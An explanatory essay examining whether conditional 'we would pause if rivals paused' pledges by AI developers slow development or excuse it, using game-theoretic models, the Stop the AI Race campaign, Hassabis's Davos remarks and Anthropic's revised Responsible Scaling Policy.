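# Whether "we would stop if they stopped" pledges slow AI development or excuse continuing it

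## What a conditional pause pledge is, and how it could become an excuse

A conditional pause pledge is a statement by an AI company or a government that it would stop or slow the development of more powerful AI if named rivals did the same. Frontier developers, also called labs, are the few companies that build the most capable AI models. They make such pledges because many of the people who run them believe both that humans could lose control of the technology and that the main effect of stopping alone would be to fall behind rivals. A unilateral pause is one that a developer or country makes without waiting for the others, and those who make a conditional pledge usually also give a reason for not pausing unilaterally.

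*When AI builds itself*, published on June 4, 2026 by Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, contains a plain example of a conditional pause pledge. It discusses the prospect of AI systems that design and build their own successors. In a passage quoted in Constellation Research's *My internal monologue reading Anthropic's big idea posts*, Anthropic says that if systems existed to let developers around the world check that the others had really stopped, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", so long as other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. PYMNTS covered the pledge under the headline *Anthropic Wants a Global AI Pause If Everyone Else Does*.

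The pledge can be read as an offer: a company that would like to stop, but not alone, tells its rivals what it would take, which leaves them one less obstacle to worry about. Anthropic's reason for not going first, as paraphrased in The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*, is that a unilateral pause would mostly hand leadership to whoever kept going. Anthropic also promised that its in-house institute would research the missing verification systems and help build them.

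One can also read the pledge as a reason never to stop. It lets the company continue with a clear conscience as long as one serious rival does, and some rival may always do so. Fortune (2026) described a coordinated pause as unlikely with three of the main labs nearing stock-market listings, and noted that Anthropic had filed confidential papers for its own listing the week before. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign-policy institute, called the proposal an "extremely complex process of AI arms control". The timing of the filing is weak evidence of Anthropic's motives, since a sincere company could also have filed that week. Still, a pledge can become a standing excuse if the company does nothing to bring about the condition for stopping and keeps citing its absence as the reason to continue.

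### Two things that go by the name of "conditional pause"

In 2023 Rohin Shah, who now heads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, used the term "conditional pause" for a quite different proposal, in which regulations would require a developer to stop improving its systems once standardized tests showed they had reached a certain level of danger. The developer could resume once it had produced good evidence that the harm would not follow. Shah preferred this to an immediate ban on larger models partly because safety researchers would have stronger models to study by the time the pause came, and partly because he expected more people to support a rule that did not require anyone to give up what they were already doing.

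The trigger in that scheme is what the model can do. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a blogger's survey of the 2023 debate, describes a similar idea called the "surgical pause", in which the leader stops just before AI becomes dangerous, and for no longer than its lead lasts. If the West were on the verge of dangerous AI and China were two years behind, the West would pause for just under two years. In theory the leading lab could do this alone, using its lead for safety work. The survey notes that OpenAI and an earlier version of DeepMind had promised to do so, with varying believability.

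At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, made a capability-triggered pledge of this sort when they agreed to halt development of their most advanced models if these passed certain risk thresholds. Fortune (2024) reported that the agreement did not define the thresholds, had no legal force, and did not cover competitors who stayed away. Shah himself had become less supportive of such pledges by December 2025, when he argued in an interview with Rob Wiblin that the safety community should stop pursuing commitments and pre-deployment evaluations.

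The pledges discussed here depend instead on what rivals do. A developer can test its own model against a capability threshold, but it has no such test for whether a competitor has stopped. Models also get closer to a capability threshold as they improve, whereas that progress does not by itself bring a halt by rivals any closer, and may delay one if more companies reach the frontier.

### The same race with two different payoffs

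Whether a pledge of the second sort can do any good depends on what the pledger would do if its rivals stopped. Discussion of the AI race often skips this question. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition for an international framework to slow development, and that the signers held that any single lab would lose too much by slowing down alone. Axios called this the classic prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would rather both stop than both race. RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* uses the same term in its title.

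Another candidate is the assurance game, in which each side prefers to stop if it is confident enough that the other will stop. Its older name, the stag hunt, comes from an example in which two hunters can bring down a stag together, but a hunter who doubts his partner will settle for a rabbit. The scores below illustrate the difference for one of two developers, and the other faces the same scores.

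| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer pauses | 4 | 0 |
| Developer races | 3 | 2 |

Let p be the developer's estimate of the chance that the rival pauses. Pausing is then worth 4p, because it yields 4 if the rival pauses and nothing otherwise. Racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2. The two are equal when 4p = p + 2, which gives p = 2/3. Above 2/3, a developer with these payoffs does better by pausing, even without punishment or treaty enforcement.

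The result changes if racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, perhaps because the developer that keeps going captures the whole market or gains a military advantage. Racing is then worth 5p + 2(1 − p), or 3p + 2, which exceeds the 4p from pausing by 2 − p. That margin is at least 1, so racing is the better choice at any p. Even a developer certain that its rival would pause would race, because racing would be worth 5 and pausing only 4. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which reassurance about the rival does not change the developer's choice.

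A binding agreement helps if it includes verification, meaning that each side can check whether the other is keeping its word. A penalty of 2 for racing alone lowers the 5 to 3 and restores the first table, but only if every cheat is penalized. If inspectors catch one cheat in three, the expected penalty is about 0.67, the payoff for racing alone is still about 4.33, and the dilemma returns. Quartz (2026) quotes Anthropic itself as writing that "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos" and that whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead.

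In both versions, pausing alone is the worst result and a joint pause beats a joint race. So when people in the industry observe that any company that stopped alone would lose out, their observation fits either game. The games differ in whether a company would stop if the others did. A company that makes a conditional pause pledge says it would, which means it claims to value a joint pause (4) above racing alone (3). It cannot sincerely make the pledge and also describe its own position as a prisoner's dilemma, because in a prisoner's dilemma it would race past rivals who had stopped.

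### Which game is it?

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the race is an assurance game, which it calls a trust dilemma. It starts from the premises of those who want the United States to race, that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first. It argues that, on those premises, a race raises the risk of war between great powers, of losing control of the systems, and of undermining liberal democracy. A state that cares about survival should therefore prefer joint control to a race it might win.

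*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher on the forum LessWrong, expresses a similar idea in algebra and quotes opponents at length. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that an arms-control arrangement would be extremely unstable in a tight race, because "breakout" is too easy and a lag of a few months could be permanent. Hunter Ash added in 2026 that building a superintelligence is equivalent to firing it, unlike nuclear weapons, which a country can build without using. He concluded that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%".

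In the essay's reply, W is the value of winning with an AI that stays under control, D is the size of the loss if the winner's AI escapes control, and q is the chance of that escape. If nobody builds, everyone gets 0. Building alone is worth (1 − q)W − qD, which drops below 0 once q exceeds W/(W + D). Above that threshold, the race is an assurance game. Ash's threshold of 50% is right only if D equals W. If D is nine times W, the threshold is 10%, and if D is 99 times W, it is 1%.

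The result depends on that ratio, and some people will put it lower. A commenter under the essay objected that, for an individual decision-maker, building superintelligence quickly could mean living more or less forever instead of dying of old age. Someone who thinks doom is only half as bad as victory is good is in a prisoner's dilemma until q passes two-thirds.

The essay's own payoffs (equal odds of winning, and losing as bad as winning is good) also imply that pausing is worthwhile only if a developer's confidence that its rival will pause is at least (1 − q)W/(qD). If doom is nine times as bad as victory is good, that threshold is 100% at q = 10% and about 44% at q = 20%. The boundary therefore marks where a joint pause becomes conceivable, and a developer near it would need far more than a rival's word. The essay is right that the badness of losing never turns an assurance game into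 a prisoner's dilemma, but a worse loss does raise the confidence a developer needs before it stops, which accounts for a good part of Aschenbrenner's fear.

*Why I Think Pause is Impossible* denies most flatly that a pause could work. It calls pausing a "robustly dominated strategy", meaning one that does worse whatever the rival does, however dangerous the players think superintelligence might be. By the algebra above, this is too strong, because pausing is no longer dominated when the danger is great enough. A weaker claim still holds. If no developer can ever become confident enough that the others have stopped, they will race in practice even if they would all rather pause.

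### How "I will if you will" can be true on both sides and change nothing

Suppose that, in the first table, both developers sincerely pledge to pause if the other does, but each privately puts the other's chance of pausing at 60%. Pausing then has an expected payoff of 2.4 and racing 2.6, so both race and get 2 each, when pausing together would have given them 4 each. Each can now point to the other's training runs as proof that it was right to be wary, and next year each may well put the other's chance of pausing at 50%.

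The announcements could have raised that 60% above the threshold, but they may not raise it much. A developer that intends to race whatever happens also gains when its rival stops (3 instead of 2), so it has every reason to make the same announcement. Economists call this cheap talk, a statement that requires no sacrifice and binds nobody. If a developer sees more than a one-in-three chance that its rival is of this type, it should race. It also has to consider whether the rival believes the developer's announcement, and whether the rival knows that its own is believed, a regress that ends only in common knowledge.

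Two conditional pledges also don't settle who stops first. "A stops if B stops" and "B stops if A stops" are both true if both stop, and also if neither ever does. Taken literally, the pledges leave each side waiting for the other, and whoever stops first scores 0 until the rival follows. Something outside the pledges has to start the process, such as a shared date or an assurance contract, which binds its signers only once enough others have signed. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes such a contract for employees: if at least N people at each frontier lab sign, each signer leaves work on advancing AI models for at least K months. The proposal leaves N and K open, but once they are set, anyone can count the signatures to check whether the condition is met.

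It is harder to tell whether the condition in a company's pledge has been met. Fortune could only presume that Anthropic's condition referred to OpenAI, Google, xAI and Meta. Fudan University, in Shanghai, understood it as a synchronized suspension by frontier laboratories in several countries, subject to effective verification, which would involve more parties. The Next Web noted that a meaningful pause would also need rules on what triggers it, what lifts it and who oversees it. Without such rules, each company decides for itself who counts as near the frontier, what counts as slowing, and whether the proof is good enough, so two honest companies can look at the same evidence and each conclude that the other has not done enough.

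The chance that a pledge's condition will be met falls quickly as the number of rivals that must stop increases. Suppose all four companies on Fortune's list must stop, and each would do so with a probability of 90%, independently of the rest. The chance that all four stop is 0.9 to the fourth power, or about 66%, which is just under the two-thirds required in the first table, even though each company is quite trustworthy.

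### Five questions that tell an offer from an excuse

A sincere pledge and an excuse use the same wording, so the difference must lie in the condition and in what the pledger does about it.

1. Can anyone meet the condition, and who would have to? An attainable condition is one that the parties can meet in practice and can be seen to meet, and that does not depend on every last rival agreeing. "If the other three largest developers stop" is within somebody's power. "If everyone stops" may be within nobody's.

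2. Who judges whether the rivals have met it, and on what evidence? A pledger that acts as its own judge can always ask for better proof. An outside judge, or a published measure, takes that freedom away.

3. What does the pledger do meanwhile to bring the condition about? It might pay for research on verification, open its own computing sites to inspectors, or lobby for a treaty. All of this costs something, and a company that only wanted cover would have little reason to spend the money.

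4. Does the pledge have a date or a review? Without one, no day ever arrives on which the pledger has to explain why it is still building.

5. What does the pledger do when rivals meet the condition in part? Two of four competitors might stop, or all four might slow down without stopping. A pledger that wants the joint halt can answer with a partial step of its own, such as delaying its next large training run. One that treats anything short of full compliance as no compliance at all can go on racing while its rivals do most of what it asked.

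## Demis Hassabis's answer at Davos and the campaign to have every AI chief executive repeat it

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking AI developers to pause training of models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for six months. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk, but the companies did not pause. Six months later Max Tegmark, who organized the letter, told The Guardian (2023) that executives had not stopped because they were locked in a "race to the bottom".

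Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of DeepMind and its head at the time, did not sign. He later gave two reasons. The first was that only the signatories would have stopped, while a pause would need the whole world, including China, and nobody had worked out who would monitor it. The second was that a long pause could make things worse even if everyone kept to it. Chips and data centers would keep improving, so after a ten-year moratorium a lone programmer might have the power of a data center at home. The race would then involve many unknown people instead of a few leading developers who know each other, as it does today. A worldwide halt would answer the first objection, but not the second unless it also covered chips.

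At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if every other company and every country would pause too. "I think so," he said. *Hassabis on the future of AI* (New Savanna, 2026) has the fullest text of his reply, in a reprinted passage by the journalist Robert Wright. Hassabis then described an international equivalent of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, where scientists would work with philosophers and economists on the final steps to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human mental abilities. He added that a pause by one company, one nation or even the whole West would be "no use unless the whole world agrees". The premise of Chang's question removed his first objection from 2023, and he did not raise the second.

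Campaigners took this as a yes, but it was a fairly soft one, since Chang had asked whether he would advocate a pause, not whether his company would carry one out. In the replies to *Michael Trazzi's Shortform*, the running posts of the activist who led the campaign described below, one reader complained that Hassabis spent most of his answer on international cooperation and little on pausing. Another doubted that he could make such a commitment, since DeepMind belongs to Google. That doubt has since become more serious. In October 2026 Cybernews' *Google’s AI prodigy drops major warning in Dublin* described him as DeepMind's chairman and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Mint's *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically* mentioned a new role after a leadership shuffle.

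### The demand and the marches

Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher, had sought this answer for months. In September 2025 he went on hunger strike outside DeepMind's London office to press Hassabis to say publicly that DeepMind would stop developing frontier models if all the other major AI companies agreed to do the same. After Davos he began seeking the same statement from the other companies' chief executives through a group called Stop the AI Race.

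The group's one-sentence demand, which Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026) quotes from its website, is that every chief executive of a major AI lab "must publicly commit to pausing frontier model development", on condition that "every other major lab in the world credibly does the same". On the event page for its first march, Stop The AI Race (2026) used a looser version that said "every other lab" and left out "credibly". Under that version, a rival's press release would be enough to trigger the commitment. Adding "credibly" lets a chief executive ask for proof first, but the demand doesn't specify what counts as proof or who decides. Adding "major" means that no lab has to wait for small companies to pause, but the demand doesn't list which labs are major.

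The pause would be narrower than some of the placards suggested. According to Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation*, existing systems would stay in use, but developers would stop training more capable ones. Researchers would move to narrower applications and safety work.

The group's marches were small by any of the reported counts. On March 21, 2026 it marched in San Francisco from Anthropic to OpenAI and then to xAI, Musk's AI company. *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI* (Campbell, 2026) reported "dozens" of protesters outside Anthropic, while Trazzi claimed nearly 200 and the event page lists 189 people as having gone. The second march, on July 11, went to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The novelist Robin Sloan, who took part, put the crowd in the "low hundreds" in *Report from the march to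 Stop the AI Race* (2026), while Hindustan Times reported over 200 and Financial Express about 400. *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez, 2026) reported about two dozen people on September 17.

### What the companies said

Financial Express noted in July that the companies had not responded directly to the demand. The only statements are ones their leaders made elsewhere, some before the first march.

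Anthropic has come closest. At Davos its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that he would prefer a slower pace but that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement", as Transformer reported in *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help*. According to Stop The AI Race, he also said that he and Hassabis would "figure something out" if they were the only two in the race. In February the company dropped an older promise to pause, and in June it published the conditional pledge quoted in the background section. Sloan (2026), in *The architecture of a pause*, thought this was probably Anthropic's clearest statement of the kind so far. Trazzi objects that Anthropic wrote that it "expects" it would pause, which he argues is not a commitment.

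The organizers point out that OpenAI's charter already commits the company to stop competing if another lab gets closer to AGI. Four days after the March event, Trazzi sent OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, a direct message asking for his view of a conditional pause. In April Altman wrote that there would be periods when OpenAI needed to work with governments and other developers on serious problems "before proceeding further". Trazzi first said that Altman "asserts" a pause may be necessary, then withdrew the word when readers pointed out that Altman had not mentioned a pause. Axios reported that by late July Altman was saying he had discussed the "need" to slow down.

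Musk signed the 2023 letter and said at the time that "we should pause", a stronger statement than the campaign asks for, although his own company kept building AI. Trazzi left xAI off the July route but said the demand still covered it. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told the New York Times in July that tightly controlling AI would mean "abandoning our values", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*.

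None of these statements is the one the marchers asked for. In the autumn, *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) still described an industry in which nobody wanted to slow down first. Rodriguez also mentions that OpenAI's 2025 safety framework lets the company relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable protections. So OpenAI had already put in writing that it may become less cautious if its rivals do. The campaign wants AI chief executives to say that they would also stop if their rivals stopped.

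### From private preference to common knowledge

Trazzi told Campbell that once everyone had agreed to the conditional pause, "I think we can enforce this". The reasoning behind that hope is that the leaders of these companies would privately prefer stopping together to racing, but each keeps going because he doubts that the others would stop. If each said publicly that he would stop, that doubt would go away, and so would the reason for racing.

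The first step looks reasonable for Hassabis and Amodei, plausible for Altman and Musk, and doubtful for Zuckerberg. An executive who means "I think so" is in an assurance game, where reassurance that the others will stop can lead him to stop too, rather than in the prisoner's dilemma that Transformer described.

The third step relies on a distinction that the philosopher David Lewis drew in *Convention* (1969). Everyone may know a fact without knowing that the others know it. Lewis called a fact common knowledge when everyone knows it, knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Michael Chwe, in *Rational Ritual* (2001), used the idea to explain why people hold ceremonies and why advertisers pay so much for the Super Bowl. Everyone in a large audience receives the message and sees, or can safely assume, that the others are receiving it too. This common knowledge helps when each person wants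 to act only if the others do.

An example with three developers, A, B and C, shows the difference. They face the payoffs of the assurance game from the background section: pausing is worth 4 if both others pause and 0 if either races, while racing is worth 3 if both others pause and 2 otherwise. Each should pause only if it believes the chance that both others will pause is above two-thirds.

Suppose all three are willing to join a joint halt, and a go-between privately tells each one that the other two are willing. A still can't be sure that the go-between reached B or C. If either was never told, it will still distrust the others and race. Suppose A thinks there is a 70% chance that B was told and, independently, a 70% chance that C was. The chance that both were told is then 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%, so A races. B and C can reason the same way, so all three race, although each wants to stop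 and knows that the others do too.

The go-between could return and assure A that the others had been told. A would then have to wonder whether B knew about this assurance, because B would still race if in doubt about A. Each further visit would answer one question and raise another. If all three speak on the same stage, each hears the others and sees them listening, which settles all these questions at once. This is the reason to demand public statements even from people whose private views are already known.

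Davos was a small test of such statements. Hassabis and Amodei told the same audience that they would prefer to go slower, so each knew that the other knew his preference. Both kept building, and both said the reason was that no agreement covered others. Statements from two companies do little because a halt depends on five or more.

### Aumann's objection

On such a stage, it becomes common knowledge that three people said they would stop, but not that they meant it. The game theorist Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that in games of this kind the words may carry no information. In his example, two players get 9 each if both take the risky, cooperative action and 7 each if both play safe. If only one cooperates, that player gets 0 and the other gets 8. Before they choose, they agree to cooperate. Aumann argued that a player who intends to play safe would make the same agreement, because that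 player gets 8 rather than 7 if the other cooperates. The other side therefore learns nothing from the agreement.

The payoffs in the background section have this structure, since a developer that plans to race still gets 3 instead of 2 if its rival pauses. It will therefore make a statement that might persuade the rival to pause, whether or not it plans to pause itself. Because the developer would make the statement either way, a rival that was 60% confident the developer would pause should remain 60% confident after hearing it. The rival needs more than two-thirds confidence to pause, so it races.

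This strong conclusion holds only if every racer bluffs. Suppose 60% of developers would really pause and all of them say so, while a share r of the other 40%, the racers, say so falsely. Confidence after hearing the statement is then 0.6/(0.6 + 0.4r). It stays at 60% if every racer bluffs (r = 1), but rises to two-thirds if three-quarters of them do and to 75% if half do. So the statement can tip the balance if more than a quarter of the racers prefer to keep quiet, provided that each sincere developer also expects its own statement to be believed.

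Zuckerberg could have said that Meta would pause if everyone else did, with no obvious downside, but he argued against tight control instead. He was talking about control in general, so this is only weak evidence that some executives who want to continue won't claim they would stop if others did. Still, it makes the claim slightly more informative when Hassabis or Amodei makes it.

### What happened when experimenters tried it

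Economists have tested Aumann's argument in the laboratory, with mixed results. Gary Charness (2000) had pairs of people play a game with Aumann's structure, in which one player could send the other a message about what they intended to do. The sender wrote the message before choosing an action in one version and after choosing in another, and in a control version nobody sent a message. When the message came first, far more pairs reached the good outcome than in the control. When the sender had already chosen, receivers had less reason to trust the message and coordination was worse.

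The theory explains why the order of speaking and deciding could matter. Someone who speaks before deciding can reason that, if the other person believes the message, cooperating is now the best choice. The other person's belief can therefore make the message true. Someone who has already decided can only try to influence the other person, which is the situation Aumann had in mind.

Kenneth Clark, Stephen Kay and Martin Sefton (2001) varied the payoffs. In one game, a player who took the safe action earned the same whatever the partner did, so had no reason to mislead the partner. In another, as in Aumann's example, a player who took the safe action earned more if the partner took the risky one. Without communication, players settled on the worse outcome. Non-binding messages moved them toward the better one, but were less effective in the game with Aumann's structure. Clark, Kay and Sefton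 read this as support for Aumann.

The two experiments suggest that talk helps, but that it helps least when the speaker gains from being believed whatever he plans to do, as AI companies do. These companies are also closer to Charness's second version than to his first. When an executive says he would pause, his company has usually already bought the chips and started a training run, so rivals have reason to think he has already made his choice. The participants in the experiments could also see the payoff table, but no AI company knows another's payoffs, which are a large part of what a pledge is supposed to reveal.

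### Who could meet the condition, and what a statement on record is worth

Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 424* (2026), called the March demand reasonable but so unlikely to succeed that protests about it would probably work better as a way to raise awareness than as a coherent plan. Wright made a similar point less kindly about Hassabis's Davos answer. In the passage that New Savanna reprints, he called it "a pretty easy thing to say", since nobody expects all the other players to agree any time soon.

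The demand is hard to meet because it covers every company. SFist (2026) remarked that it would require the agreement of all Chinese companies, which "seems impossible". Even if the companies were willing, and each had the 90% chance of stopping assumed in the background section, the chance that eight other labs all stop would be only about 43%.

Trazzi's answer on China is that its labs would stop if the United States and China made an agreement. One government's decision would then replace several separate ones, but the chief executives he is protesting against could not meet that condition themselves. Katja Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, expects more of them. She asks what exactly prevents Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei, who are rich, well connected and in some cases famously good at getting their way, from agreeing among themselves and then approaching China's leader.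 In her view they are not bringing "their A game". She underrates the difficulty of verification, which she treats as a detail they could work out. But she has a point about effort, and Hassabis partly supported it when he said that the leading developers were few and knew one another.

The best reply to Alexander and Wright is that a statement on record can be quoted back at its author, as has already happened once. In late July an OpenAI employee who posts as Roon wrote that if a global slowdown could be coordinated he would "likely press that magic button". Sébastien Krier, who leads frontier policy development at Google DeepMind, replied with a cartoon in which a gunman waits for two figures who are saying "We must pause". Krier had made his account private by the time Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast *Doom Debates*, devoted an episode to the cartoon. Because Hassabis's Davos answer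 was on record, Shapira could object to more than the cartoon's tastelessness. His first complaint was that Krier had contradicted Hassabis and left it unclear whether Hassabis spoke for the company.

That is a real disadvantage, though a small one, and Hassabis's answer had also helped his company. According to Alexander, it was why the March protest left Google DeepMind alone. A company that means to race would also want to make a pledge that keeps protesters away, so Aumann's problem applies again. The organizers did include Google DeepMind in July.

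Quoting a promise back to someone also works best when he has broken it, and a person who promised to stop if everyone else did cannot break that promise while anyone is still building. Critics can only ask what he has done to bring the others along. Hassabis can point to his July proposal for a US-led standards body that could slow the industry if needed (Constantin, 2026, *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*). In September he also said of Amodei's plan for pacing development that the "direction is correct" (Hindustan Times, 2026, *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*). But the marchers' sentence does not ask for any such effort, so a chief executive could meet their demand in full by repeating it and doing nothing more.

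The campaigners have since turned to governments. In September Trazzi called a march to ask San Francisco's mayor and supervisors to declare an emergency and enforce a pause within the city, a request that one of his readers called implausible. Stop the AI Race then appeared as a partner in Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, planned for October 20. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) reported that the protesters wanted regulation by Congress and a freeze on rapid AI development, with no mention of what rivals would have to do first.

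## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy: from stopping alone to stopping only in certain competitive conditions

Anthropic's original promise to stop, made in September 2023, did not depend on what its rivals did. It was part of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks from its own models. On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the promise with a version in which the duty to delay depends largely on what competitors are doing.

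### What Anthropic promised in 2023

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) both open with a summary that restates the original commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm without "safety and security measures that will keep risks below acceptable levels". If the models became dangerous before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would have to wait, whatever anyone else was doing. Neither summary mentions competitors.

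The full texts did contain exceptions, and their scope matters to the dispute over whether Anthropic later broke its word. The 2023 document allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, for example if a clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, was developing AI so recklessly that it would soon cause a global catastrophe unless stopped. Anthropic would consult governments before loosening anything. In October 2024 it added a much wider exception in a footnote. If another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, because its contribution to the risk would be small. If it did, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

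A defender of the 2026 change can therefore argue that the policy always had an exception for competitors. This is a stretch for the 2023 text, since a commercial rival with somewhat weaker safeguards is not a rogue state on the verge of causing a catastrophe. The argument is better for the period after October 2024, although continuing was still an exception to the rule of stopping. Anthropic's own *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) also counts against the argument, since it describes the previous policy as a commitment to bring its models' risks down to acceptable levels "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same".

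The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on, which made later coordination harder between labs and with governments. He also thanks the company for announcing the change before it had to act on it. According to Mowshowitz, Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change from inside Anthropic, thinks the specific commitments were a mistake in the first place. Even if Karnofsky is right, the damage to trust remains. A rival deciding whether to believe Anthropic's conditional pause pledge, published in June 2026, would know that the company had withdrawn an unconditional one just over three months earlier.

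### Why Anthropic changed it

Anthropic presents the change as a response to a collective action problem. The danger to society depends on what all developers do, so a rule based only on one company's models can miss important risks. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused to put safeguards in place while others went on without strong ones, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research and serve the public. The world could end up less safe as a result. Anthropic concedes that this situation has not yet arisen, but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

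One of the argument's two claims is that a careful developer adds little risk when others are already creating it. Anthropic calls this marginal risk analysis. How much risk the developer adds depends on the kind of risk. Suppose a rival's model has a 10% chance of leading to a catastrophe and Anthropic's has a 5% chance. If both chances come from the same terrorist group, which would use whichever model has the weaker safeguards, releasing Anthropic's model adds almost nothing to the 10%. But if each model might independently escape its developer's control, the combined chance is 1 − (0.90 × 0.95), or 14.5%, so Anthropic has added 4.5 percentage points.

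The other claim is that a developer at the frontier makes its rivals safer through its research, its example and its influence on lawmakers. In the independent case, these effects would have to cut the rival's risk from 10% to about 5.3% just to cancel out the risk Anthropic adds. That is possible, but it would be a large reduction. The length of the pause also matters. A developer that stops for years may well lose its standing, whereas Anthropic judged in November 2026 that it could delay its next big training run by at least six weeks.

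### What the appendix on competitors requires

Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. The recommendations are stricter, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Appendix A sets out when competitors' behavior would oblige Anthropic to do more.

Its two commitments to delay apply only to "highly capable" models. In version 3.0 this meant models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year. The first three rows of the table below paraphrase the appendix, and the last row shows the case the appendix leaves out.

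| Situation | What Anthropic commits to | Does it have to delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will very soon, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | Require a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | Yes, as needed, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with a highly capable model, or close to one, can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk | Match or exceed those competitors' overall protection | Yes, as needed, until it does |
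| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |
| Competitors are close, and at least one has weak or unproven safeguards | Nothing further under the appendix | No |

If Anthropic has a significant lead, it still has something like its old duty to wait until it can make the case for safety. But that duty is much harder to trigger than to end, because it applies only if Anthropic has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have such a model, and it lapses once Anthropic stops believing that its lead is significant.

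A lead that clear may be uncommon. In *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Mathur reports Amodei's view that leading American companies are often only a few months apart and that Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind American ones. Anthropic does not put a number on "significant", but if it meant six months, the company would seldom have a significant lead over its American rivals.

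If Anthropic has no lead, whether it must delay depends on its rivals' safeguards. If all of them can show that they have contained the risk, Anthropic must be at least as careful as they are, and delay until it is. This commitment lapses if a single competitor near the frontier falls short, or if the evidence about that competitor is poor. Suppose two of three rivals publish excellent safety arguments and the third publishes almost nothing. Anthropic might copy a good safeguard from either of the first two, but the appendix would not require it to delay.

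So the commitment is weakest in a close race against a careless rival, which is when the pressure to cut corners is likely to be greatest. This follows from Anthropic's argument that stopping alone would do harm in that situation. The appendix therefore never requires Anthropic to lose ground because a rival is careless.

In that situation, Anthropic still promises to maintain its existing protections against misuse and to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. If it decides that AI systems like its own pose a high risk overall, and it justifies continuing partly by pointing to other developers, the report must compare its safeguards with theirs and explain how the comparison affected the decision. The report must also list what Anthropic has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role, the report needs approval from Anthropic's board and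 its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its public mission. Having to list its public warnings and efforts to encourage regulation twice a year would make it harder for a company to keep citing its rivals while doing nothing about them.

Some press reports described a simpler rule. The Indian Express's *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reported that Anthropic would not stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one. The appendix has no such test, and in one respect it is looser, because Anthropic's duty as leader can end without a rival releasing anything.

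### From version 3.0 to version 3.4

Anthropic revised the policy four times between April and July 2026 without changing the three competitive situations or what each requires. But since version 3.1, of April 2, it has made clear in the appendix that it may also pause in cases not covered there. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, the company writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" development or deployment in such cases to make its models safer.

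Anthropic says on its policy page that it had always been free to do this and had only stated it more clearly. The sentence creates no obligation, but it means Anthropic cannot excuse continuing by arguing that its own policy required it.

Version 3.2 gave the trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 narrowed the definition of a model that could help create novel biological or chemical weapons. Changes to the meaning of "highly capable" matter most for the appendix, because its commitments to delay do not apply until a model qualifies.

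By version 3.4, a model could qualify in two ways. The first was being able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. The second was for Anthropic to observe or expect AI progress at twice the rate it would see without significant help from AI, provided that automation was plausibly a large part of the reason and the trend seemed likely to accelerate further. Anthropic illustrates the doubling with a year in which computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold, for a ninefold gain. Fitting two such years of progress into one would give an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate of progress in this sense.

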